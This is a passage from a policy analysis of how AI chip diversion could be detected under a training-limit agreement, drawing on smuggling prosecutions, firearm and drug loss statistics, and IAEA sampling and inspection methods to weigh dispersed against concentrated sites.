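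More officers won't produce more cases immediately. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in white-collar investigations, told Gerut that most of these cases take years to develop, so current investigations may not lead to charges for several years. Some smuggling that looks undetected today may already be under investigation. The public record will also show less smuggling in recent years than actually occurred. Lui's indictment, for example, came five months after Epoch AI's estimate and concerns servers that allegedly left in 2023 and 2024.

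### Why 25% of the volume is not a 25% chance per server

Epoch AI's 25% is the share of smuggled computing power that eventually became public, and most of that share was in a few very large batches. It is therefore a poor substitute for the chance that inspectors notice each removal, which the earlier calculation of a thief's odds requires. Using it that way would give a thief who takes eight servers one at a time only a 10% chance of going unnoticed.

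Suppose all schemes are the same size, each takes one server at a time, and noticing any removal exposes the whole scheme. If a quarter of the schemes are detected, so is a quarter of the volume. The implied chance of noticing each removal depends on the size of the schemes.

| Servers in each scheme | Chance of noticing each removal | Chance of catching someone who takes eight servers |
|---|---|---|
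| 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 25% |
| 80 | 0.36% | 2.8% |
| 804 | 0.036% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

The same 25% could therefore hold whether an eight-server theft is almost certain to be discovered or almost certain to be missed. The known cases point towards the lower rows, because two schemes that each involved thousands of servers account for 90% of the alleged computing power.

Real schemes vary in size, which makes the average even less informative. If half of all smuggled chips moved in large schemes with a 50% chance of exposure, and the other half in small schemes that nobody noticed, the overall rate would still be 25%, even though someone planning to take eight servers would run no risk of exposure.

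Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many removals there were, including those nobody noticed. Random sampling could provide part of that information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing randomly chosen chips through their shipping papers, checking serial numbers at data centres, and asking owners at short notice to send particular chips back. They propose these as enforcement tools, but the results would also help estimate the detection rate. If owners couldn't produce 20 chips out of a random 1,000, about 2% of all chips would be missing. If investigators had already known about three of those 20, they would have been detecting about 15% of the losses.

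BIS could also compare its files with an outside list, such as the 50 shipments C4ADS found in trade records. If BIS had independently known about five of them, that would suggest it learns of roughly 10% of similar shipments. The estimate would be less reliable if both relied on the same records, or if BIS had learned of all five by breaking up a single network.

Neither method would show how often inspectors notice a server leaving a supervised site, because most exported chips are not supervised this way. An inspection agency could measure this by staging removals, much as airport authorities test security by sending people through with fake weapons. With the agreement of a few senior people, staff would take out a server or replace it with a dummy, and the agency would record whether its inspectors noticed and how long they took. Inspectors need an 8.3% chance of noticing each removal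 to have even odds of detecting a thief who takes eight servers. At that rate they would notice about eight of 100 staged removals, compared with about one if their chance were 1%. A hundred tests would usually be enough to tell these rates apart, and the agency could run them at both large and small sites.

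## Whether more sites mean more openings

Keeping chips at many sites gives a thief more places to try. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the US export rule of January 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that each new data centre deployment abroad "introduces an additional vector for diversion". But a small site also holds fewer chips, so a thief gains less from each success.

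A simple model with illustrative numbers can combine the two effects. Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 chips, held either at one site or at 100 sites of 1,000 chips each. Each site, whatever its size, has a 2% chance of failing during the agreement, and a site that fails loses all its chips. Sites fail independently of one another.

| Outcome | One site of 100,000 chips | 100 sites of 1,000 chips |
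|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
| Chance of losing at least 64 chips | 2% | 87% |
| Chance of losing at least 6,400 chips | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of losing all 100,000 | 2% | practically zero |

The 87% is the chance that at least one of the 100 sites fails, or 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>. A single failure yields 1,000 chips, many more than the 64 H100s that could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six months. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> in that time, a thief needs about 6,400 chips, so seven sites must fail, which is unlikely when an average of two fail.

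Spreading the chips across more sites therefore makes the loss more predictable but doesn't reduce the average. This is safer if a thief needs many more chips than the average loss to do harm, and riskier if a thief needs fewer. The average loss here is 2,000 chips, so 100 sites are safer than one if only a 10<sup>26</sup> run is dangerous, but much less safe if a 10<sup>24</sup> run is. Making the sites even smaller doesn't help prevent a 10<sup>24</sup> run. With 6,250 sites of 16 chips, about 125 would fail, and a thief would need the chips from only four of them.

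The result also depends on the size of the total stock. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Losing 2% of that total would mean losing 440,000, far above any threshold considered here. Dividing the world's chips among 22,000 sites of 1,000, rather than 220 sites of 100,000, would make a 6,400-chip loss less likely only if each site's chance of failing were below about 1 in 7,500.

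Small-lot diversion doesn't empty a site, though. Suppose a thief can take only eight servers from any site before somebody notices. The average loss is then about one chip with a single large site and 128 chips with 100 small ones, because the thief has 100 times as many chances to take the same amount. But a large site might make a bigger theft easier to hide. If inspectors overlook a gap of up to 6.4% of the stock at any site, a thief could take 6,400 chips from the large site but only 64 from each small one, and the average loss would be 128 chips either way. So the effect of using more sites depends largely on whether inspectors at a large site can notice that eight servers are missing.

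### Whether small sites are easier to rob

In the model, a small site has the same 2% chance of failure as a large one, which may be too low. If each small site has a 6% chance of failing, the average loss rises to 6,000 chips and the chance of losing at least 6,400 rises from 0.4% to 39%. Once a small site's chance of failure passes about 2.7%, about a third higher than a large site's, dispersal no longer reduces the chance of losing at least 6,400 chips, although it still makes much larger losses less likely.

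Smaller sites may be less secure, partly because some security costs are the same at any site. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people and costs perhaps $350,000 a year. That is roughly 1% of the value of the chips at a site with 1,000 H100s worth about $31 million, but about 17% at a site with 64 worth $2 million, where the owner would be tempted to rely on a lock and an alarm instead. By this reasoning, sites with a few dozen chips would probably be much less secure than very large ones, but sites with 1,000 needn't be.

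The smuggling cases offer some evidence on the related question of whether small buyers get less scrutiny. The $120 million order that Liu described was big enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia's staff, which implies that some smaller orders wouldn't have triggered one, although the cut-off isn't public. Ten orders of $12 million each might have avoided a visit, and each would have bought 240 H100s, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 48 days.

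US rules have treated small buyers more lightly too. Under the January 2025 rule, since dropped, companies in most countries could buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. They had to notify BIS, but the chips didn't count towards their country's cap of 49,901. Thirty such buyers could together have bought more than the cap. By contrast, CSIS counts 19 requirements for companies that wanted broad permission to build data centres abroad, including reports on installation, security in transit and the vetting of staff.

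The low-volume limit may have been sensible for export control, where the aim was to keep most countries a generation behind the leaders, but it would be far too high for an agreement that limits training. Running at half their peak speed, 1,699 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a week and 10<sup>26</sup> in less than two years.

A draft US rule of March 2026 would also have applied stricter checks to larger exports. Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* reports that shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, would have needed only a simplified review. Larger installations would have needed clearance before the buyer could apply for a licence, and the largest would have required talks between governments. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's newer chips, 1,000 of them could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks.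 The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days of the press reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

So small orders get less scrutiny, at least on paper, but it is much less clear that they are more likely to be diverted successfully. Nvidia's visit apparently didn't stop the $120 million order from being diverted, and Company-1 allegedly passed an audit covering more than 2,000 units. A big customer attracts more checks, but it also has the money to defeat them, and its supplier doesn't want to lose the account.

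The size of an order can also differ greatly from the size of the buyer. In the Houston case, Hsu's company paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order. The Wire China reports that another company, Fortune Global, had wired Hsu's company exactly that deposit amount two days earlier. A seller who asked where the deposit came from might have found that what looked like a major customer was a middleman with little money of its own. The equivalent check for a supervised site would be to find out who pays for the building and the electricity.

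### A comparison with gun dealers

None of the chip cases compares large sites with small ones. To find out whether small sites lose more, it helps to look at other valuable goods that many different businesses hold under official supervision.

US gun businesses are a fairly good match, because they keep serial-numbered stock that government inspectors count. They need a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and must report a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it. ATF's *FFL Inventory Losses* (an FFL is a federal firearms licensee) defines a loss as a gun that the business recorded receiving but can no longer account for. During inspections, ATF staff check every gun in stock against the records, and this is how most missing guns are identified.

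ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses* gives rates for the three main types of business:

| Type of business | Thefts per 1,000 businesses per year, 2022–23 | Losses per 1,000 businesses per year, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| Pawnbrokers | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Manufacturers | 7.1 | 14.3 |

Thieves stole from pawnbrokers almost three times as often as from dealers, even though both follow the same federal rules. If small AI sites were that much weaker than large ones, the model's 2% would become nearly 6%, and most of the benefit of dispersal would disappear.

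The figures don't show that size is the cause. Pawnshops, unlike data centres, are open to the public and take in goods from strangers. ATF's tables also don't show how many guns each business holds. Manufacturers have fewer thefts than dealers but more losses. If manufacturers hold the most guns, as might be expected, larger stocks may be harder to steal from and harder to keep track of. But many licensed manufacturers are small workshops, so this inference is unreliable.

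Reported losses also depend on inspections. Loss reports fell by 29% between 2019 and 2020, from 1,354 to 956, as the pandemic reduced inspections, and ATF says that businesses are less likely to report losses when nobody inspects them. If inspectors visit pawnbrokers more often than dealers, that alone could raise pawnbrokers' recorded losses. Inspections are a weaker explanation for the gap in thefts, which is just as wide, because an owner doesn't need an inspector to notice a break-in.

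Not all missing guns were diverted, either. By the end of 2023, police had recovered 35% of the 11,733 guns stolen from licensed businesses in 2022 and 2023, but only 2.6% of the roughly 21,200 reported lost in those years. One likely reason is that many of the "lost" guns went to lawful buyers and somebody forgot to record the sale. Mistakes like these would be a problem for an AI agreement, because eight stolen servers are easier to hide in a register that is usually wrong by a few. Servers are far fewer and more expensive than guns, so their records ought to be better, but nobody has tested this at supervised sites.

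The gun figures better show how unevenly the risk is spread. From 2016 to 2020, ATF counted 6,052 losses among an average of about 87,000 active businesses. If these losses had fallen at random, about 200 businesses would have had more than one, but 843 did. ATF's *Federal Firearms Licensee (FFL) Theft/Loss Report* shows a similar pattern for a single year, in which ten dealers and pawnbrokers accounted for 2,615 of the 13,173 guns lost or stolen, or 20%. Some of these businesses may simply have large stocks.

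Uneven risk doesn't weaken the case for dispersal much. Suppose ten of the model's 100 sites each have a 20% chance of failing and the other 90 are perfectly safe. The average chance is still 2%, the chance of some loss is 89% instead of 87%, and the chance of losing 6,400 chips falls to about 0.1%. Inspectors who learned which ten sites were weak could also focus on them or close them.

Reports of stolen and lost controlled drugs are plentiful but unsuitable for comparing large holders with small ones. Hospitals, pharmacies, wholesalers and manufacturers must all report thefts and significant losses to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and there were 37,047 reports in 2018. But in *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023), the DEA declined to define a "significant" loss and left the judgement to each business. A manufacturer may treat steady losses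 in production as normal and not report them, while repeated small losses elsewhere may need a report. This would make large holders look safer than they are.

Some of the drug figures are also wrong, or at least very odd. The Data Liberation Project, which obtains and publishes government records, found that Nebraska pharmacies had reported nearly 6.6 billion units stolen in break-ins in the first nine months of 2022. According to its *DLP Dispatch #8* (2023), that is 100 times the total for all other reported break-ins since 2010. Reports of losses by Texas companies that dispose of unwanted drugs rose from 22 in 2018 to 3,913 in 2021, which looks more like a change in reporting than a rise in crime.

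### One owner with many sites

So far we have assumed that each site fails independently. This may be a worse assumption than giving every site the same 2% risk, because one company can own many sites and order the staff at all of them to cooperate in diversion.

Suppose again that there are 100,000 chips, but that diversion depends on the operator rather than the site. Each operator has a 2% chance of turning dishonest, and a dishonest operator diverts every chip it holds, so the number of sites no longer affects the risk of diversion.

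| Independent operators | Chips held by each | Operators that must fail to lose 6,400 chips | Chance of losing at least 6,400 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 18% |
| 15 | about 6,700 | 1 | 26% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2 | 6% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.4% |

Going from one operator to ten makes a large loss nine times as likely, because any of the ten could supply enough chips alone. The risk falls below that of a single operator only at around 50 operators. The worst arrangement in this model is a moderate number of large companies, which is roughly how the cloud computing industry is organised, with a few companies each running many data centres.

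In the known smuggling cases, the diverters seem to have needed one cooperative owner rather than access to many sites. Company-1 alone allegedly supplied most of about 80,000 chips, and the 2025 audit involved only three of its warehouses. Epoch AI observes that every known diversion case went through middlemen. The Houston network used several warehouses and more than one source of chips, but the relabelling was allegedly coordinated through one group chat. None of the prosecutions involves a gang accused of breaking into a series of unconnected companies.

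Prosecutors may find schemes that involve the chips' owner easier to uncover, since a single owner leaves a single set of accounts. If a hundred servers were stolen in unrelated thefts, police would handle each as a small case, and perhaps nobody would connect them. But a diverter who wants thousands of chips has good reason to seek an owner's cooperation. The owner can order the chips, receive them and explain their absence, so the diverter needs to corrupt only one set of people, once.

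A host state can do the same to all the operators in its territory. If there is a further 2% chance that the state orders every site to hand over its chips, the chance of losing at least 6,400 chips is 4.0% with one site and 2.4% with 100 independently owned sites. Dispersal is still safer on this measure, but a single site is now less than twice as risky, down from five times. If ordinary theft is rare compared with state seizure, the two arrangements are almost equally risky.

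Spreading the chips across countries would restore some independence, since governments don't usually take orders from each other. But Scher and Thiergart argue that keeping AI computing power in few places makes monitoring easier, because fewer governments have to take part. A government that joins reluctantly may also be the most likely to cheat.

Having more sites makes a large state conspiracy harder to keep secret. If a state took chips from 100 sites, at least 100 site managers would have to know or look away. If each had a 1% chance of talking to an inspector, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and these would suit a dispersed system well. They would be much less effective against a state that wanted only 64 chips, because it could choose one small site with a loyal manager and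 take them all from there.

### From smuggled boxes to supervised servers

The smuggling cases differ from a supervised site in several ways, most of which suggest that stealing from a supervised site would be harder.

Most of the smuggled chips were new and in boxes. Diverting a server already installed in a data centre is harder, because somebody has to disconnect it, remove it from the rack and get it out of the building, and its users notice when it stops responding. These obstacles are modest, since technicians do all of this whenever a server breaks.

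Other goods also go missing in transit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database has recorded 730 thefts and attempted thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material since 1993. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the share that occurred during authorised transport at nearly 70% in the past decade. The figures don't give the number of sources in transit or in buildings, so they don't show whether a given source is safer in a building. By contrast, ATF counted more than 15,000 guns lost or stolen from businesses in 2023 and 4,390 in interstate shipments.

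Moving chips to large sites would itself create chances for loss and theft. Under the draft treaty's 120-day deadline, thousands of small lots could be on the road in the same few months, some of them before anyone has checked the register. From 2017 to 2023, about 0.02% of the guns entering US commerce each year were lost or stolen in transit. At that rate, only 20 of 100,000 chips would go missing, but a server is worth far more than a crate of pistols and would attract more capable thieves. Guards and sealed lorries could reduce the risk. Leaving chips at small sites would avoid much of it, though some would still travel for deliveries and repairs.

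Ownership is probably the most important difference. Company-1 allegedly wanted its servers to disappear, so nobody on the premises had a reason to report them missing. An owner robbed by an employee would report the loss, so the smuggling cases make employee theft look easier than it is. If the site's operator is the thief, its position is much like Company-1's, except that it can't choose when inspectors first learn of its chips.

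That exception depends on an opening register made before any theft. BIS had no such register for Company-1's warehouses. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which inspectors count the chips at the start, then use cameras to confirm that they stay. Such a system can reveal a shortfall of eight servers, whereas in the smuggling cases even thousands could go missing without contradicting any official count.

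An agreement would presumably also have more inspectors than BIS, which had six export control officers for most of Asia in 2025. Six inspectors who each visited one site a day could visit 100 sites in 17 working days, but would need more than 14 years to visit 22,000. A well-staffed agency could therefore do better than the smuggling cases suggest, but spreading chips across a very large number of sites would recreate the shortage of inspectors that helped the smugglers.

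The effect of the resale market is harder to judge. Smugglers could sell openly in China. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and one batch of about 2,000 chips, which would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, reportedly sold for $103 million. A worldwide agreement would make it illegal to buy a stolen server anywhere, so a technician who stole one might struggle to sell it. But if the agreement also made chips scarce, the remaining buyers would pay more. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to tighter export controls, which suggests that a ban can increase the reward for breaking it. The most likely result seems to be that fewer opportunists would try and the professionals would be better funded.

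The smuggling cases are most likely to be falsely reassuring about states that break an agreement, because a state doesn't need a resale market. With such violators in mind, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Smugglers had to pay for false leases, hire people to stick on labels and worry about the police, whereas a government can supply real leases and officials and controls the police. Prosecutors caught several of the smugglers because they kept placing orders. A government that needs eight servers and already has them in a building on its own territory can wait, because it has no reason to keep ordering.

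## Counting servers across many sites

Whether a government could quietly take eight servers from a building on its own territory depends on how well inspectors can count the ones that stay. Servers are easier to count than much of what nuclear inspectors check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and a lot of that material is powder, gas or liquid, which operators have to measure rather than count. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for the accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings, its accounts can easily be out by 80 kilograms even if nobody has diverted any. That is ten times the amount the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

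When a site holds whole objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the records to match the physical count exactly. Any discrepancy calls for investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. This method, called item accounting, suits AI servers because each one has a serial number. A 1% uncertainty in a stock of 100,000 chips could hide the loss of 1,000, enough to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months. With item accounting, even one missing server would show up as a serial number in the register with no matching machine.

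Inspectors have to follow up every gap in the count, even if many turn out to be careless paperwork, as happens with guns missing from dealers' stock. If they wrote off one missing eight-chip server per site as a clerical error, someone who controlled 100 sites could collect 800 chips, enough for a 10<sup>25</sup> run in under five months.

The record of arms control is somewhat encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union declared the number, type and location of weapons limited by some of their treaties, then checked each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems of this kind, or in the strongest version of the IAEA's. But these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is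 limited evidence. An older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and item accounting for chips would have the same weakness.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't always have to check everything. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers on a random sample of the chips at a site, and the IAEA has a standard formula for the size of such a sample:

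n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>), rounded up

Here N is the number of servers in the stock, d is the number missing, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of overlooking all the missing servers. If inspectors check n servers at random, any particular missing server is left out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that all d are left out is about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that this approximation overstates the necessary sample by at most three checks.

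Inspectors don't know d in advance, so they set it to the smallest loss they want to be able to detect. For AI chips, this goal quantity depends on the training limit. The table uses goal quantities of 8, 80 and 804 servers, which would supply six-month training runs of 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It assumes a total stock of 12,500 servers (100,000 chips). The first three columns of results use the IAEA's common detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%.

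| Servers missing | Checks for a 20% chance of noticing | For 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | 4 | 11 | 36 | 47 |
| 80 | 35 | 108 | 355 | 460 |
| 8 | 344 | 1,038 | 3,127 | 3,905 |

Reading a serial number might take a minute, but starting up a server and having it list its chips could take ten. At ten minutes per check, one inspector could do the 47 checks in a working day, the 460 in two weeks, and the 3,905 in 81 working days. A treaty that forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore needs far more inspection than one that forbids only runs above 10<sup>26</sup>, even when all the chips are in one building.

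The table assumes that an inspector who picks a missing server always recognises that it is missing, which isn't true if a dummy server has taken its place. If the test catches only half of all dummies, the sample needed to detect eight missing servers doubles to about 7,800. If it catches 30%, even testing all 12,500 servers gives only a 94% chance of finding at least one dummy. A check that reads only the label may catch no dummies, in which case a larger sample doesn't help.

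A thief might also take one chip from each of 64 servers and leave the servers in place. The IAEA calls this kind of loss a partial defect. With 64 affected servers instead of eight, inspectors need to check only 572 servers for a 95% chance of picking at least one affected server. But the servers would still start up and run with seven chips each, so the inspectors would have to count the chips inside.

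The IAEA's sampling method treats all the items in a group as holding the same amount of material, as Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*. This is a problem for sites with a mix of servers, because different generations supply different amounts of computing power. Four newer servers can do the work of eight H100 servers, so a sample designed to detect the loss of eight servers has only a 78% chance of detecting the theft of the four newer ones.

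Inspectors can correct for this by sampling each generation separately. If half of the 12,500 servers are newer models and the rest are H100s, they need to check 3,295 of the newer servers, where four missing are enough to matter, and 1,953 of the H100s, where it takes eight. This raises the total from 3,905 checks to 5,248. A thief gains no advantage by taking some of each kind. For example, the chance of overlooking the theft of two newer servers and four H100s is still 5%.

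The timing of counts matters too. The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts, from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. For stolen chips, the equivalent is the length of the training run. One large count a year would come too late if a thief took eight servers the day after it and needed them for six months.

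Smaller monthly counts work better than a single large one. If all eight servers disappear at the start, inspectors who check a fresh random sample of 757 servers each month have a 95% chance of noticing within six months. They make 4,542 checks in that time, about 16% more than in a single count, but they have a 39% chance of noticing in the first month, when the thief has done only a sixth of the training.

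### Thin and concentrated removal

The number of sites doesn't affect these sample sizes, as long as inspectors choose servers at random from the whole register, but it does affect how much they have to travel. If the 12,500 servers are spread evenly over 100 sites, inspectors would visit about 38 sites to check a random sample of 47 servers, and nearly all of them to check 460. If there are two servers at each of 6,250 sites, they would have to visit about 3,300 sites to make the 3,905 checks needed to detect a loss of eight servers.

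Inspectors with a limited travel budget might prefer to visit a few sites and count every server there. If they choose ten of the 100 sites at random, they still check 1,250 servers, a tenth of the stock, but their chance of noticing a loss now depends on how the thief has spread the thefts across the sites.

| What is missing | Full count at 10 of 100 sites | 1,250 checks spread at random over all sites |
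|---|---|---|
| 8 servers from every site (800) | certain to notice | practically certain |
| All the servers at 5 sites (625) | 42% | practically certain |
| 1 server from each of 8 sites (8) | 58% | 57% |
| 8 servers from one site (8) | 10% | 57% |

If every site is missing servers, the first full count will reveal it. But if five of 100 sites are empty and the rest are complete, inspectors who visit ten sites at random have a 58% chance of missing all five. The chance that the first empty site isn't among the ten is 90/100, the chance that the second isn't either is 89/99, and so on, and 58% is the product of the five fractions.

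Taking a few servers from each of many sites is therefore easier to notice than emptying a few sites, at least for inspectors who count whole sites. This is true even of a very small theft. Someone who wants eight servers does best to take them all from one site, because inspectors who fully count ten of 100 sites would miss the theft 90% of the time. An operator with 100 sites gains more from the 90 that inspectors won't visit this year than from being able to take a few servers from every site.

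Inspectors can close that gap with fairly little work. If they check one server at every site, they will find any site that has been completely emptied, because whichever server they pick there will be missing. They would still have to make 100 visits, but each could be short. Electricity use would probably also reveal an emptied site, since a building with 125 H100 servers draws about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, and almost all of that would stop. Removing eight servers lowers the load by only 6%, which could be mistaken for a week of lighter use, so inspectors still have to count servers to detect when only a few are taken from each site.

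Random checks lose their advantage if the operator can predict them. An operator that knows which ten of its 100 sites will be inspected can remove the servers from any of the other 90, and if it learns which servers will be checked, it can make sure those are in place. The inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves and announce each server only once they are in the data hall.

### Failed chips as cover

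A gap in a rack may only mean that a chip broke. A thief could therefore report working chips as failures and take them away as waste. The number of chips a thief could hide this way depends on how many really fail, and there is little public information on that.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US academic computing centre over 11.7 million chip-hours. Staff there replaced chips that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers a different set of 848 chips and reports serious memory errors in six, which staff "likely replaced". Six chips over the 855 days of records is about 0.3% a year. That rate leaves out chips that failed for other reasons, and most of the errors came during initial testing.

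*DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives a direct count for a less typical system, a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s (an older Nvidia chip). One chip, or 0.8%, needed replacing in a year. With only one failure, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

Faults are much more common than replacements. In Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s, 30% of the 419 interruptions came from the chips or the links between them, and 17% came from the chips' memory, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). That is about 197 faults in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have been replacing about 8% of its chips a year. Most of them probably needed only a restart, as did 50 of the 58 incidents in *DumpsterCluster*.

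At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a working assumption between the two lower figures, a stock of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If chips fail independently, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √450, or 21. An inspector who questions only totals more than two standard deviations above the average would miss roughly 42 chips falsely reported as failed.

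Dividing the stock among more sites increases this cover if inspectors judge each site alone.

| Equal sites | Honest replacements per site | Excess within two standard deviations, per site | Excess over all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 42 | 42 |
| 10 | 45 | 13 | 134 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 424 |

The total number of chips that can be hidden grows with the square root of the number of sites, so 100 sites can hide ten times as many as one. If they were H100s, the 42 chips from a single site would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in nine months, and the 424 from 100 sites would perform 10<sup>25</sup>.

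The method does not work for very small sites. At 1,000 sites of 100 chips each, an average of 0.45 chips would fail per site each year, so a single reported failure could never look suspicious. About 640 of the sites would have no real failures each year. An operator who falsely reported one failure at each of those sites would gain about 640 chips, enough for a 10<sup>25</sup> run in six months, and no site would report more failures than ordinary bad luck could explain.

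The thief needs to know the real number of failures first. Adding four false failures to every one of the 100 sites would push nearly half of them over the line, because many would already have had five or more real ones. An operator can wait until December and add only as many false failures as each site's total allows, but a technician at one site probably can't. Inspectors would also face false alarms, since about four of 100 honest sites would cross the line each year by chance. Raising the line to avoid these would let a thief report more false failures.

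### Pooled records and returned parts

Pooling the records removes the extra cover. If inspectors add up the failures from all 100 sites, they expect about 450 and see 874, which is 20 standard deviations too many. They should also total the failures by operator. Suppose one of ten operators runs ten of the sites and reports about four false failures at each. No single site would stand out, but the operator's total would be more than six standard deviations above the expected 45.

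Nuclear inspectors already combine small sites in this way. IAEA rules allow the agency to treat several sites as one accounting area, and a "catch-all" area can cover many small holdings in a country, with each location recorded separately. Data centres also keep records that inspectors could use. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes the maintenance tickets at a cluster of more than 1,000 chips run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Each ticket gives the affected chip, the type of fault and the time, and 41% of the tickets concern hardware faults. A treaty could require operators to send such tickets to the inspectors, along with the serial numbers of every chip removed and its replacement.

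But pooling only averages out chance variation. It doesn't tell inspectors what rate to expect from an honest operator, and the public figures range from 0.3% to 0.8% even before allowing for differences between chips. An operator whose real rate was 0.3% could report 0.8% and hide 500 of 100,000 chips, whether they were at one site or at 100. That is more than the number of sites adds in any row of the table. Comparing owners would expose one whose reported rate was unusual, but a host state could tell all of its operators to report the same false rate.

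Chips don't fail independently either. Cui and colleagues report that one chip in the earlier set of 848 produced 99% of a particular kind of memory error. A defective factory batch could cause a cluster of real failures at one site, which would make an honest owner look guilty.

Requiring operators to hand in every failed chip avoids most of these problems, because inspectors no longer need to judge whether the reported number of failures is plausible. They ask for 450 broken chips with 450 registered serial numbers, and the operator can't hand over a chip that somebody has sold or moved. The draft treaty's rule on certifying the destruction of broken chips would partly achieve this. A thief could still forge the serial number on an old dead chip, and a chip that won't start can't identify itself electronically, so inspectors would need to examine the chip closely or have the manufacturer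 do it.

Destruction also matters because some replaced chips still work. Operators may retire a chip that needs frequent restarts, since one unreliable chip can interrupt a job that uses thousands. Someone assembling a small covert cluster could still use it. If one in seven of the 450 chips replaced in a year were usable, they would supply the 64 needed for a 10<sup>24</sup> run. The risk is greater where a supplier replaces a whole eight-chip baseboard to fix one fault, because seven working chips then leave the building with the faulty one.

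A dummy server draws no power, so it could also pass for a real one that a technician has switched off for repair. Cui and colleagues put the availability of their H100 servers at about 99.3%. At that rate, around 88 of 12,500 servers would be out of service at any moment, and eight dummies could pass for some of them. At a site with 125 servers, about one would be down on average, so a single dummy there would look normal.

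If an operator passed off a missing server as broken, its absence wouldn't look normal for long. In one H100 failure that Cui and colleagues traced, the server was back in service after 19 hours. Inspectors who record which servers are down and ask again a week later should find that most have returned. They would physically check the remaining ones first. Pooling records across sites also helps, because an operator could otherwise reuse the same excuse at several sites or move the same broken server between them.

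### Inspecting several sites at once

All these counts will be wrong if an operator fills gaps by moving servers or dummies between sites ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA calls this borrowing, and counters it by inspecting two or more sites in a country at the same time or in quick succession, so that operators can't present the same nuclear material at more than one. It may choose sites of the same type, such as reactors that use the same kind of fuel, or sites that supply one another.

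For AI chips, inspectors would need to inspect together only the sites that hold the same model of server and are close enough for a van to travel between them. If 100 sites fall into ten regions a day's drive apart, inspectors can take the regions one at a time, provided they can move faster than the servers or watch the roads between regions. If inspectors distrust the host state, they should inspect sites with different owners together too.

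The notice that nuclear inspectors usually give would be too long for server counts, because a van can carry servers from one site to another overnight. For routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, although it may make some visits unannounced. Used nuclear fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive, so a day may not be long enough to borrow much of it from another site.

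A better model is the short-notice random inspection that the IAEA developed for factories that make nuclear fuel. The operator regularly files data on its operations in an electronic "mailbox" without knowing when inspectors will come. The inspectors arrive at a random time and compare the site with what the operator has declared. An AI data centre could file a list every morning of the servers on site, including any under repair. If two were missing that day, the operator would have to admit it or file a false list, and borrowing replacements after the inspectors set off would work only if the inspectors were slow to arrive. The IAEA accepts such inspections at fuel factories as a substitute for simultaneous ones, which need far more people.

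Staffing is the main difficulty in inspecting many sites at once. At a minute per serial number, one inspector can count a site of 125 servers in about two hours. A hundred inspectors, one at each site, could therefore count all 12,500 servers in a morning. That is the same total work as one inspector spending 26 days in a single large building, but the agency would need all 100 inspectors available on the same day and would have to pay for their travel.

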